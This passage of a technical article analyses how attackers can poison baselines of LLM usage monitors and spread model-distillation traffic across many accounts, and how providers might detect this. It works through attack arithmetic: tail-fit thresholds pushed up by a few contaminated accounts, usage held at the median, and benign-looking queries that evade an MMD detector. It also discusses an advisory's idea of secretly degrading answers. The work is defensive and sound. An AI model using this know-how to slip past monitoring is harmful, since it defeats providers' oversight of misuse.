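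An attacker can also use poisoning to lower a threshold, aiming to cause so many false alarms that the provider turns the monitor off. Adding 10,000 nearly idle accounts to 10,000 accounts from the test population would lower the level that 1 account in 10,000 exceeds from 3,981 requests to 3,017, and twice as many legitimate accounts would raise alerts. Leaving inactive accounts out of the baseline prevents this simple version of the attack. A raised threshold is harder to notice because it produces no complaints.

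### How far poisoning can move an average

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much damage poisoning can do to one of the simplest detectors. The detector computes the mean of past data and flags any new point farther from it than a fixed radius r. For a single number such as daily requests, the upper threshold is the mean plus r. The detector includes each new point in the mean unless it flagged that point.

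The analysis assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the method and its current state, and every point they add pulls the average as far as an unflagged point can. This follows the standard security rule that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its method secret. The damage is the shift in the average, measured in radii.

If the detector never forgets anything, i attack points added to n original ones shift the average by at most

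ln(1 + i/n)

Each new point matters less than the one before because the average already contains more data. If the detector instead keeps a window of fixed size n, every attack point moves the average by the same r/n, and the shift is

i/n

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the two formulas give very different amounts of work:

| Shift in the average | Attack points needed with unlimited memory | Attack points needed with a fixed window |
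|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Unlimited memory is much safer, but it is little use to a provider whose traffic keeps changing. A longer window slows the attack in proportion to its length, but it also slows adaptation to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov also tried different rules for choosing which old point to discard. When they discarded the point most similar to the new arrival, which keeps the data varied, the shift still grew linearly, and on data with many dimensions it grew even faster than under the plain rule.

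### The share of the data that an attacker supplies

Those figures assume that all the new data come from the attacker. In a baseline computed from many customers, legitimate traffic keeps arriving and pulls the average back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the new points, and the average has already shifted by D radii. Per new point, the attacker pushes the average up by v/n radii on average, and legitimate data pull it back by (1 − v) × D/n. The two balance when

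D = v / (1 − v)

The expected shift is capped, however long the attack lasts. The cap is 0.053 radii if the attacker supplies 5% of the data, 0.25 radii at 20%, and one radius at 50%. To achieve an expected shift of D radii, an attacker must supply at least D / (1 + D) of the data.

Kloft and Laskov tested the formula on web traffic. They recorded 145,069 requests to a research institute's servers over ten days, drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data, and added 69 attacks based on 20 known exploits. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences, and they set the radius for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the formula predicted that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In simulations, the exploit predicted to need 15.2% got through at 16% but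 not at 14%, and one predicted to need 5.5% got through at 6% but not at 4.5%. On these data, an attacker could therefore come close to the cap.

Heavy misuse of an LLM service would be much farther outside the boundary. In the test population, the mean of 167 requests and the radius of 3,814 add up to the correct threshold of 3,981. An attacker who controlled 5% of the accounts could raise that threshold by about 200 requests. To hide an account that makes 10,000 requests a day, the attacker would have to raise it by 1.58 radii, which requires controlling 61% of the accounts.

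This result is less reassuring for real monitors because they don't meet two of the analysis's assumptions. The analysis assumes that all legitimate data start out within the radius, but no finite radius contains all of a heavy tail. It also assumes that the radius never changes. Kloft and Laskov keep it fixed because people usually set it by hand after looking at alarms, and because a detector that learned its own radius could also be poisoned through the radius. A usage monitor that refits its tail every night learns its own radius, so it could be poisoned in this way.

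### Why a poisoned usage monitor goes quiet

The cap also assumes that the detector accepts all legitimate data. Once the average has shifted, the detector may start to reject some legitimate points, which leaves fewer of them to pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a stop rule. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit m, the detector returns to an earlier safe state. In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) also switch updating off for a while. The expected shift is then at most

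(v + m × (1 − v)) / ((1 − v) × (1 − m))

When v is 5% and m is 0.5%, the limit they found workable in their experiment, this is 0.058 radii, barely above the original cap.

This stop rule doesn't work for a usage threshold. Their detector flags points that are too far from the average in any direction, so a shift towards the attacker leaves legitimate points outside on the other side and raises false alarms. A usage monitor flags only high counts. If poisoning raises its threshold, fewer legitimate accounts exceed it, so the rule never triggers.

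The provider should instead check whether there are fewer alerts than expected. With a million accounts and a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a fall from 100 false alarms a day to 50 would be obvious. A group of 10,000 accounts should produce only one a day, so a few days without any mean little, and the provider would do better to count the accounts above a lower level of usage. About 200 of the 10,000 should exceed 478 requests. If 50 contaminated accounts join them, the count rises to 250, more than three standard deviations above normal. Growth of 9% in everyone's usage would raise the count by the same amount, but it would also raise the median from 132 requests to 144, whereas the contaminated accounts would barely change it. Growth confined to heavy users would still look like poisoning in these figures, so someone has to examine the accounts to tell the two apart.

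### Who supplies the baseline

When a monitor compares an account only with its own past usage, the account supplies all the data, so its share v is 100% and v / (1 − v) has no upper limit. Robust estimators don't help much, because even a median shifts to the new usage once that usage fills more than half the window.

A thief who uses a stolen key while its owner is still using it has nearly as much control over the baseline. The thief's requests are added to the owner's in the same daily count, so the baseline contains no unaffected days that could pull it back toward its original level.

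The danger is greater when the threshold is a multiple of the baseline, because the margin then grows with the baseline. In the earlier example, the monitor flags any day above three times a weighted average with a 30-day memory. In the worst case, that threshold could rise by 13% a day, doubling in about six days. An account's own history therefore can't be the only protection against a patient account holder.

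Pooling customers restores the cap, but the provider has to decide what counts as one data point. Some baselines, such as the average number of tokens per request, give every request equal weight, so large customers have most of the influence. On Alibaba's small model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. If they all worked together, the cap would be nine radii. Giving every client equal weight reduces their share of the weight to 1.2% and the cap to 0.012 radii.

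Weighting accounts equally has the opposite weakness, since it gives influence to anyone who controls many accounts. Five per cent of a million accounts is 50,000, which would be hard to open unnoticed, but 5% of a peer group of 200 is only ten. Peer groups are useful because they are small and specific, but this also makes them easier to poison than the whole population. A provider could count only accounts that have existed for some months and paid their bills, though the baseline would then provide little information about new customers.

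### Why tail fits are the least resistant

The formulas so far concern the average. A threshold for rare events depends on the tail, which much less contamination can distort. Suppose a provider has 10,000 accounts from the test population and fits a power law to the roughly 200 above 478 requests, using the Hill estimator. The threshold is

478 × (N / (n × f))^(1/alpha)

where N is the number of accounts above 478, n is the total number of accounts, f is the target false-alarm rate and alpha is the estimate. On clean data this is the most accurate method so far. With a target of 1 in 10,000, 90% of such baselines would give a threshold between about 3,100 and 5,100 requests, a narrower range than for a generalized Pareto fit or sorted counts.

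Now suppose that 50 abusive accounts, 0.5% of the total, have entered the baseline without raising an alert. Each makes about 3,980 requests a day. The table shows each method's threshold for a baseline that otherwise matches the test population exactly.

| Estimate | Clean baseline | With 50 contaminated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 132.0 | 132.2 |
| Hampel rule | 239 | 241 |
| Tukey's fence | 267 | 270 |
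| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 614 | about 1,110 |
| Hill fit | 3,981 | about 29,000 |
| Generalized Pareto fit | 3,981 | about 100,000 |

For legitimate accounts, the logarithm of usage divided by 478 requests averages 0.4. Each contaminated account contributes 2.12, so fifty of them raise the average to 0.74 and lower the Hill estimate of alpha from 2.5 to 1.34. Extrapolating this much heavier tail to the 1-in-10,000 level gives a threshold of 29,000 requests, which is seven times too high. Fewer than one legitimate account in a million makes that many requests, so the monitor would hardly ever raise an alert.

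The same 50 accounts would move the mean by only 19 requests, and with a fixed radius the threshold would move by the same amount. Refitting the tail increases the error in the threshold to 25,000 requests.

Even five accounts would raise the Hill threshold to about 5,000. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates, for several other detectors, the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would need. A provider could calculate the same figure for its own monitor by adding artificial accounts to a copy of the baseline and counting how many it takes to raise the threshold by, say, a quarter.

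The fits that are most accurate on clean tails are also the easiest to distort, because they have to be sensitive to the largest accounts.

For a large provider, sorted counts are a good compromise. With a million accounts, 5,000 of them contaminated at 3,980 requests, the 1-in-10,000 level stays at about 3,981 because contamination below that level can't raise it. Contaminated accounts above the threshold can raise it, but they also trigger alerts, which gives reviewers a chance to remove them. A small provider can't rely on sorting, which is why it needs a tail fit.

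### Why one experiment found poisoning easy and another found it hard

Direct evidence comes from other kinds of monitoring. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for traffic floods on Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. It flagged any five-minute period that departed too much from those patterns and relearned the patterns every week.

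PCA captures variation in traffic, so an attacker could add irregular traffic along one route until the detector treated variation on that route as normal. On clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After a week in which the added traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. With a 20% increase, its performance was close to chance. The detection and false alarm rates fell together, as they would in a poisoned usage monitor.

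Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that slow poisoning also worked, with a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks of increasing traffic by 5% a week. The team later ran its slow attacks on simulated traffic, because the real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often worked badly even without an attack. Discarding flagged data before each retraining didn't stop the attacks, because each week's poison was mild enough to get past a detector already loosened by the previous week's poison.

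The defence, also called Antidote, replaced the variance with a measure based on the median absolute deviation and used a cutoff that allowed for longer tails. It roughly halved the attacker's success rate and performed only slightly worse than the original on clean data. However, the detector only had to recognise the usual patterns of traffic. Robust measures are much less useful for estimating a 1-in-10,000 level, which it didn't have to do.

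Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, got nearly the opposite result with industrial sensors. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It raised an alert when the reconstruction differed too much from the input. The simulated attacker knew everything about the network and its retraining schedule, and could gradually feed it false readings. Two poisoning algorithms succeeded for some types and sizes of attack. But on SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, the detector caught all ten relevant attacks.

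Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- On the network, the attacker could add traffic freely. In the plant, false readings had to remain plausible alongside those of other sensors, because water levels, flows and pumps affect one another.
- The PCA detector learned only from the previous week. The autoencoder added new readings to its existing training data, which probably diluted the poison, much as unlimited memory does in Kloft and Laskov's formula.
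- Rubinstein and colleagues counted the share of floods that the detector missed. Kravchik and Shabtai required a particular attack to cause no alert at all, while the detector also stayed silent on clean data, so an attack that was only partly hidden counted as a failure.

If two algorithms fail, a third might still succeed. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments therefore can't establish security guarantees, and that only a bound can.

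LLM usage is more like the network than the plant, because customers choose how many requests to send and no physical law ties one account's count to another's. Monitoring several related measures at once, such as requests, tokens and working hours, might recover some of the plant's protection, but the relationships between them are loose and customers can change them at will. A usage baseline may therefore be easier to poison than the autoencoder was.

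### Capping each customer's contribution

Because v / (1 − v) grows with v, keeping v small should limit the shift. Suppose one customer owns all 50 contaminated accounts in the tail-fit example. If the provider limits each customer to five accounts in the baseline, the Hill threshold rises to about 5,000 requests instead of 29,000.

A cap also reduces the influence of large legitimate customers. A company with 500 busy accounts would count as five, so the fitted tail would be too light and the company's accounts would raise more alerts than the target allows. If the company grows, the baseline hardly moves, and the provider has to give it a separate threshold. To apply the cap, the provider also has to know which accounts belong together, which is easy when a company has one contract and difficult when someone opens accounts under many names.

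### Keeping a frozen reference

The provider can keep a second, fixed baseline from a period that reviewers have checked, and compare it with the one that updates. Limiting how far the threshold can move in each update doesn't prevent a long series of small steps, but comparing the two baselines shows their total effect. If the provider investigates whenever the updating threshold is more than 50% above the fixed one, slow poisoning can raise it by at most that much before an investigation begins.

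Under this approach, genuine changes in usage require reviews. A launch that doubles everyone's usage would trigger only one investigation for the whole population, but references for individual accounts create far more work. If 1% of a million accounts outgrow their references in a month, the ten reviewers would have 10,000 cases, or 50 days' work. Reviewing only accounts that also exceed 1,585 requests, roughly the busiest thousand, would cut this to about ten cases if heavy accounts outgrow their references at the same rate as others.

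A frozen reference also goes out of date, and each replacement gives an attacker another chance to poison it. A provider might use software to decide when the old reference no longer fits, but an attacker could target that software too. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies such attacks on tools that detect changes in malware. Until more is known about these attacks, a person should approve each new reference.

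### Delaying new data

Waiting before adding new data to the baseline gives other evidence time to arrive. The owner of a stolen key may notice the bill, a bank may reverse a payment, or reviewers may close the account for another reason. The provider can then leave the account's whole history out of the baseline. Kloft and Laskov suggest a shorter delay to check for false alarms. Their detector would collect data for perhaps 24 hours, estimate the false-alarm rate, and update only if the rate was acceptable.

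Delaying the data also slows the response to legitimate change. After the launch that doubles usage, a 7-day window overloads the ten reviewers for 3 days without a delay and for 17 days with a 14-day delay. Dividing each count by the same day's median avoids most of this, because only the data for the tail then have to wait. The level can update immediately with little harm, since the median is hard to poison.

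A delay slows an attack that depends on each update accepting a little more than the last, but it doesn't lower the cap on the eventual shift. It also doesn't help with misuse that nobody discovers.

### Trimming the tail

A provider that leaves the largest accounts out of the fit to reduce contamination in the tail has to account for the missing values. Suppose a clean baseline has 200 accounts above 478 requests, and the provider deletes the top 50 and fits the rest as if nothing were missing. The Hill threshold falls from 3,981 to about 1,500 requests, and more than 1,100 legitimate accounts per million trigger alerts instead of 100.

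A better version keeps the deleted accounts in the calculation but records only that each was at least as large as the largest remaining one. This gives the right threshold on clean data, although treating the top 100 accounts this way raises the threshold's standard error from about 15% to 21%. In the contaminated baseline, it lowers the threshold from 29,000 to about 12,000 requests, which is still three times too high because the 50 abusive accounts continue to count as large legitimate ones.

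Trimming also makes the monitor slow to detect a real change at the top of the distribution. If the heaviest customers start running far more agents while everyone else stays the same, most of the evidence is in the accounts the fit trims. Checking the largest accounts by hand works better, as it does for sorted counts. In this example, reviewers would need to check about 51 accounts, roughly a quarter of a day's work for the team.

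### Setting an absolute limit

All these defences limit how quickly or how far a baseline can drift, but when the baseline is built from a single account's history, they can only delay a deliberate shift. The provider can add a usage ceiling that no automatic update can raise, and review any account that reaches it, even if the usage looks ordinary against that account's history.

In the test population, a ceiling of 10,000 requests a day would affect 10 legitimate accounts per million, rising to 57 after the launch that doubles usage. Each affected account needs a review, but a reviewer can approve a higher limit for a known customer so that the same account doesn't need review every day. The higher limit should still be finite, because otherwise anyone who stole that customer's key could send unlimited requests.

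The ceiling has to rise as normal usage grows, and someone has to decide when to raise it. If the provider waits too long, more legitimate customers will need approval, and reviewers may start to grant it without checking. If the ceiling rises automatically with the baseline, an attacker who poisons the baseline can raise the ceiling too.

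## Misuse spread across many accounts

An organisation that wants millions of outputs can stay under a per-account threshold by spreading its requests across many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

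That is about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign. Spread over a month, it would be 22 a day, which is light use for anyone who works with a model. Even if an account made all 670 in one day, it would be far below the test population's threshold of 3,981 requests. About 8,600 legitimate accounts per million would be busier that day.

Activity varied widely between accounts. Moonshot made 3.4 million of the exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 each, five times the overall average. Some may have exceeded a daily threshold, but Anthropic gives neither the distribution nor any thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how many.

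A threshold on single accounts forces the attacker to open more of them, but not many more. At just under 3,981 requests a day per account, 16 million exchanges take about 4,020 account-days, which 134 accounts could supply in a month. Lowering the threshold would force the attacker to use more accounts, but false alarms would rise faster. Because the test population's alpha is 2.5, making the attacker use c times as many accounts multiplies false alarms by c^2.5. Doubling the number of accounts needed would raise false alarms from 100 per million to 566, and a tenfold increase would raise them to about 31,600.

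### Setting a threshold for a group

To detect misuse spread across many accounts, the provider links accounts that seem to belong together, adds up their usage, and applies a threshold to the group. Anthropic traced the campaigns it found through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, which suggested that software was balancing the load between them.

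Suppose 500 linked accounts each make 400 requests a day. None looks unusual on its own, because 3% of legitimate accounts make more than that. Together they make 200,000 requests a day, while 500 accounts drawn at random from the test population make about 83,000 in total on average. A random group of that size would reach 200,000 only about once in 90,000 draws, nearly always because it included one account with extremely high traffic.

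The provider can remove the influence of that one account by counting how many members exceed a moderate request rate. About 32 of 500 ordinary accounts make more than 300 requests a day, compared with all 500 in the coordinated group.

A careful attacker could hold every account to 132 requests, the population's median. The group's total would then be below average, and no volume threshold would catch it. Usage across the accounts would still be suspiciously even, since a random group of 500 almost always has some members above 300 requests. But usage would be just as even at a university that gives every student the same small quota.

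Unlike in a random draw of accounts, usage in a real group also rises and falls together, because students share deadlines and a company's employees share working hours. Group totals therefore vary much more than the test population implies. The provider has to calibrate a group threshold on real legitimate groups, and it has far fewer of these than accounts. A conformal alert with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would need 9,999 legitimate groups of comparable size.

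### The cost of testing so many groups

A million accounts can raise at most a million alerts a day, but they can form far more groups, since just twenty accounts can form more than a million different groups.

A provider that can link accounts by payment, infrastructure, timing and content can require any one of these links or any combination, which gives 15 grouping rules. Applying each rule over three window lengths makes 45. To keep the total number of false alarms unchanged, the provider could allow each rule 1/45 of the old false-alarm rate. If group totals have a power-law tail with an alpha of 2.5, this multiplies every threshold by about 4.6. Because the rules overlap, this correction is stricter than necessary, but some correction is still needed.

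Unrelated accounts can also be linked by chance. Suppose a million accounts each send their first request of the day at a random time. Each account then shares its starting second with about 12 others on average. If the provider links only pairs that coincide on two days, chance still produces about 67 pairs, and requiring three days leaves almost none. But many programs start exactly at midnight or on the hour, so the provider would have to exclude scheduled times or require many more coincidences.

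Links between accounts can also chain together. If one account shares a payment card with a second, and the second shares a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address) with thousands of strangers, a simple rule that groups linked accounts puts them all in one group.

A provider that groups accounts by similar usage and then tests whether their usage is similar will find that it is. It can avoid this by forming the groups from payment or network data, or by forming them on one week's traffic and testing them on the next week's.

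Some legitimate groups of accounts have every kind of link. A university class may share a network and a payer, work to the same deadline, and paste the same assignment into the model. A licensed reseller sends many customers' requests through one system. Anthropic found that attackers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, so the provider can't simply exempt universities.

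A correctly identified proxy network may still carry traffic unrelated to distillation, because its customers want different things. One network in Anthropic's report ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. According to an article in Lawfare, paying customers of such networks include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Most of them aren't distilling anything, though they may all be breaking the provider's rules.

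### Comparing the content of the queries

Payment and network links between accounts are fairly easy to break. The Lawfare article describes intermediaries who generate fake IDs and, when a fake isn't enough, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people. Query content is harder to disguise because a distiller needs answers on particular subjects.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test whether a batch of queries differs as a whole from past benign ones. The batch, or window, can come from one account, a group, or all of a service's traffic. The detector works in four steps:

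1. A sentence encoder, a small language model, turns each query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together.
2. The detector draws 1,000 pairs of batches from past benign queries and measures how much the two batches in each pair differ. It sets the threshold at the 95% quantile of these differences.
3. It compares the new window with 20 benign batches of the same size and averages the results.
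4. If the average exceeds the threshold, it flags the window.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a similarity score for two queries, which is 1 if their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

similarity = e^(−distance² / (2 × h²))

The width h decides how quickly similarity falls with distance. Liu and colleagues average over four widths so that the result doesn't depend on one choice. The squared discrepancy is then

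MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the benign batch − 2 × average similarity between them

If both batches come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0. Suppose instead that the new window's queries are all variations on one task, with an average similarity of 0.8 to one another. If the benign queries have an average similarity of 0.5 both to one another and to the new queries, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

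Mixing in harmless queries weakens this signal quickly. If a share s of the window is attack traffic, the expected MMD² is s² times its value for a pure attack. At a 10% share, the signal is 1/100 of its full strength, and at 5% it is 1/400. Halving the share therefore means the window must be about four times as long to detect the attack.

### What the detector caught

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairs of attack and normal query sets, with windows of 1,500 queries. They compared MMD with six other detectors, including PRADA, one of the earliest designed to catch model theft. PRADA measures each query's distance from its nearest neighbour and checks those distances for an abnormal pattern. Another detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of the benign data, adjusted for the data's spread in each direction.

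| Windows flagged | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack queries (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% attack queries | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% attack queries | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% attack queries | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| Only attack queries | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

MMD is clearly the best of the three here. The Mahalanobis detector caught more windows at a 5% share, but it also flagged one benign window in seven.

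PRADA was built for image queries, where its designers reported that it caught every attack without a false alarm. On text, the original version flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, which is no better than chance. The figures in the table come from a version that Liu and colleagues adapted to text.

Detection was much worse than average in two of the 14 pairs. At a 10% attack share, MMD caught at least 99% of windows in 12 pairs, but only 61% and 51% in the other two. In both, the attack queries were text based on Wikipedia, and the normal ones were questions from reading-comprehension tests, which often use Wikipedia passages. At a 5% share, detection in these two pairs fell to 4%.

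The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is also less certain than it looks. A threshold at the 95% quantile should produce 5% false alarms, and the detector did produce 5.3% when it used a single benign batch for comparison. Averaging over 20 batches makes the scores steadier, but the threshold still comes from single comparisons, which vary more. This mismatch probably explains the low rate, which the provider can't set directly. The rate is also based on only about six false alarms in 2,100 windows, too few to tell how the detector would behave at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

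### Why the detector still needs groups

The test population makes about 167 million requests a day, or 111,000 windows of 1,500. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, that means about 330 false alerts a day for a team that can review 200 alerts a day. Each alert covers 1,500 queries, possibly from many accounts, and doesn't show which queries caused it.

Distillation would also be a small share of the total. If the 16 million exchanges had reached this population over 30 days, they would have made up 0.3% of its traffic. Getting the same signal as from a 10% share would take windows about a thousand times as long, or 1.5 million queries. Over that many queries, a news event or a new customer could easily shift the content more than the attack does.

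Grouping accounts raises the attack share. If a quarter of a proxy network's traffic is distillation, these results suggest that a window of 1,500 queries from that network would be enough to detect it. An account that sends only attack queries could be tested alone, because detection of pure attacks stayed near 100% in windows as short as 100 queries, and the average account in Anthropic's report sent 670. But detection was only 4.8% in 100-query windows with a 10% attack share.

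These results come from public datasets, used in place of a provider's real traffic. Only one of the 14 pairs used real chatbot conversations as its normal traffic, and it kept only those about medicine. In each of the other 13, the normal queries came from a single benchmark task, such as classifying film reviews or news articles. A provider's traffic covers many subjects and keeps changing. A new law firm customer's first week of queries might differ from the benign pool as much as an attack does, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher in practice.

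### When the reference data contain attacks

The detector relies on past traffic being benign, which is hard to guarantee, as an earlier section showed. Liu and colleagues tested its robustness by adding attack queries to the reference pool and recalculating the threshold.

| Attack share of the reference pool | Clean windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
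|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The formula for mixtures explains nearly all of this table. When the reference pool is contaminated, the signal depends on the difference between the window's attack share and the pool's. The detector flags almost no windows when the shares are equal, about 60% when they differ by five percentage points in either direction, and 90% or more when they differ by ten. If 5% of the pool is attack queries, a clean window therefore looks as abnormal as one with 10% attack queries.

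This failure is easier to notice than a poisoned usage threshold, because heavy contamination causes many false alarms here, whereas a poisoned usage threshold stops a monitor from raising alarms. Contamination of 1% is harder to notice because it leaves false alarms unchanged while cutting detection at a 5% attack share by almost half.

An attacker can also choose queries that resemble benign ones. In a test on one task, judging whether film reviews are positive, this cut detection from 84% to 70% at a 5% attack share, though the detector still caught every window at shares of 10% or more. Choosing such queries also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%, where guessing would score about 50%. Liu and colleagues caution that stronger attackers could do better, for example by paraphrasing their queries.

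### The signals in the US advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which advises providers on how to respond to distillation. The advisory, listed as AA26-251A in WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic named. China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

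The advisory recommends watching several usage patterns, and SecureWorld describes others from the advisory's more detailed pages. Legitimate customers can produce all of them.

| Signal | A legitimate customer who might produce it |
|---|---|
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | A developer who runs coding agents day and night |
| Maximum usage from a new account at once | A company that has just switched from another provider |
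| Enterprise-scale throughput | A small firm whose product has become popular |
| Matching timing and behaviour across a pool of accounts | A class with a deadline |
| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | A research group running a benchmark |

The first signal compares an account with others on the same plan. It is useful because, according to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among several developers. If the plan has a usage cap, many heavy users' usage will equal the cap, and the provider can count how many days in a row each account reaches it.

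The second signal requires a baseline of other accounts' first days. An attacker can avoid it by increasing usage slowly, but then gets fewer outputs from each account. If the provider closes each account after ten days and the attacker increases usage steadily to full use over that time, each account produces about half as many outputs as it would at full use from the first day.

The signals are more convincing together, for example when 50 new accounts reach their maximum on the first day and share a payment card.

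The agencies also want providers, cloud platforms and resellers of model access to compare their data. If a campaign splits its traffic equally between four providers, each sees only a quarter of it. But pooling data increases the number of groups to test and requires sharing information about customers who have done nothing wrong. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for this, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection they would have.

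### Degrading answers in secret

The advisory's most contentious recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. SecureWorld's examples are shallower reasoning, different but still correct reasoning, and changes of style. The provider wouldn't tell the user, because a distiller who knew could switch to another route, but it should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes.

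It is unclear how sure a provider has to be before degrading answers. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the measure as meant for "high-confidence" malicious requests. Even high confidence leaves many mistakes at this scale. If a provider degraded answers for 24,000 accounts and was right about 90% of them, 2,400 legitimate accounts would get worse answers. With group thresholds, one wrong decision could affect a whole university.

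The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that these customers would have no way to know their service had been degraded. They therefore wouldn't appeal, as users can when they lose an account by mistake, so the provider would have to review a random sample of degraded accounts to find out how often it was wrong.

Secrecy may also be least effective against the distillers it targets. The advisory describes distillers with sophisticated systems that detect countermeasures and switch routes automatically. They can send the same question through two accounts and compare the answers, or test the model on problems with known solutions. An ordinary customer is unlikely to do either and will probably conclude that the model has got worse. Now that the advice is public, heavy users who have never been flagged may suspect that they are getting worse answers too.

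Giving a wrongly suspected customer a different but correct explanation does little harm, but shallower reasoning could leave a bug in their software. If a provider secretly alters answers at all, it seems safer to make only changes that leave them equally good, though these may also hinder distillation less. When it only suspects an account, the provider can openly ask for verification or impose a temporary limit, which a legitimate customer can see and contest.
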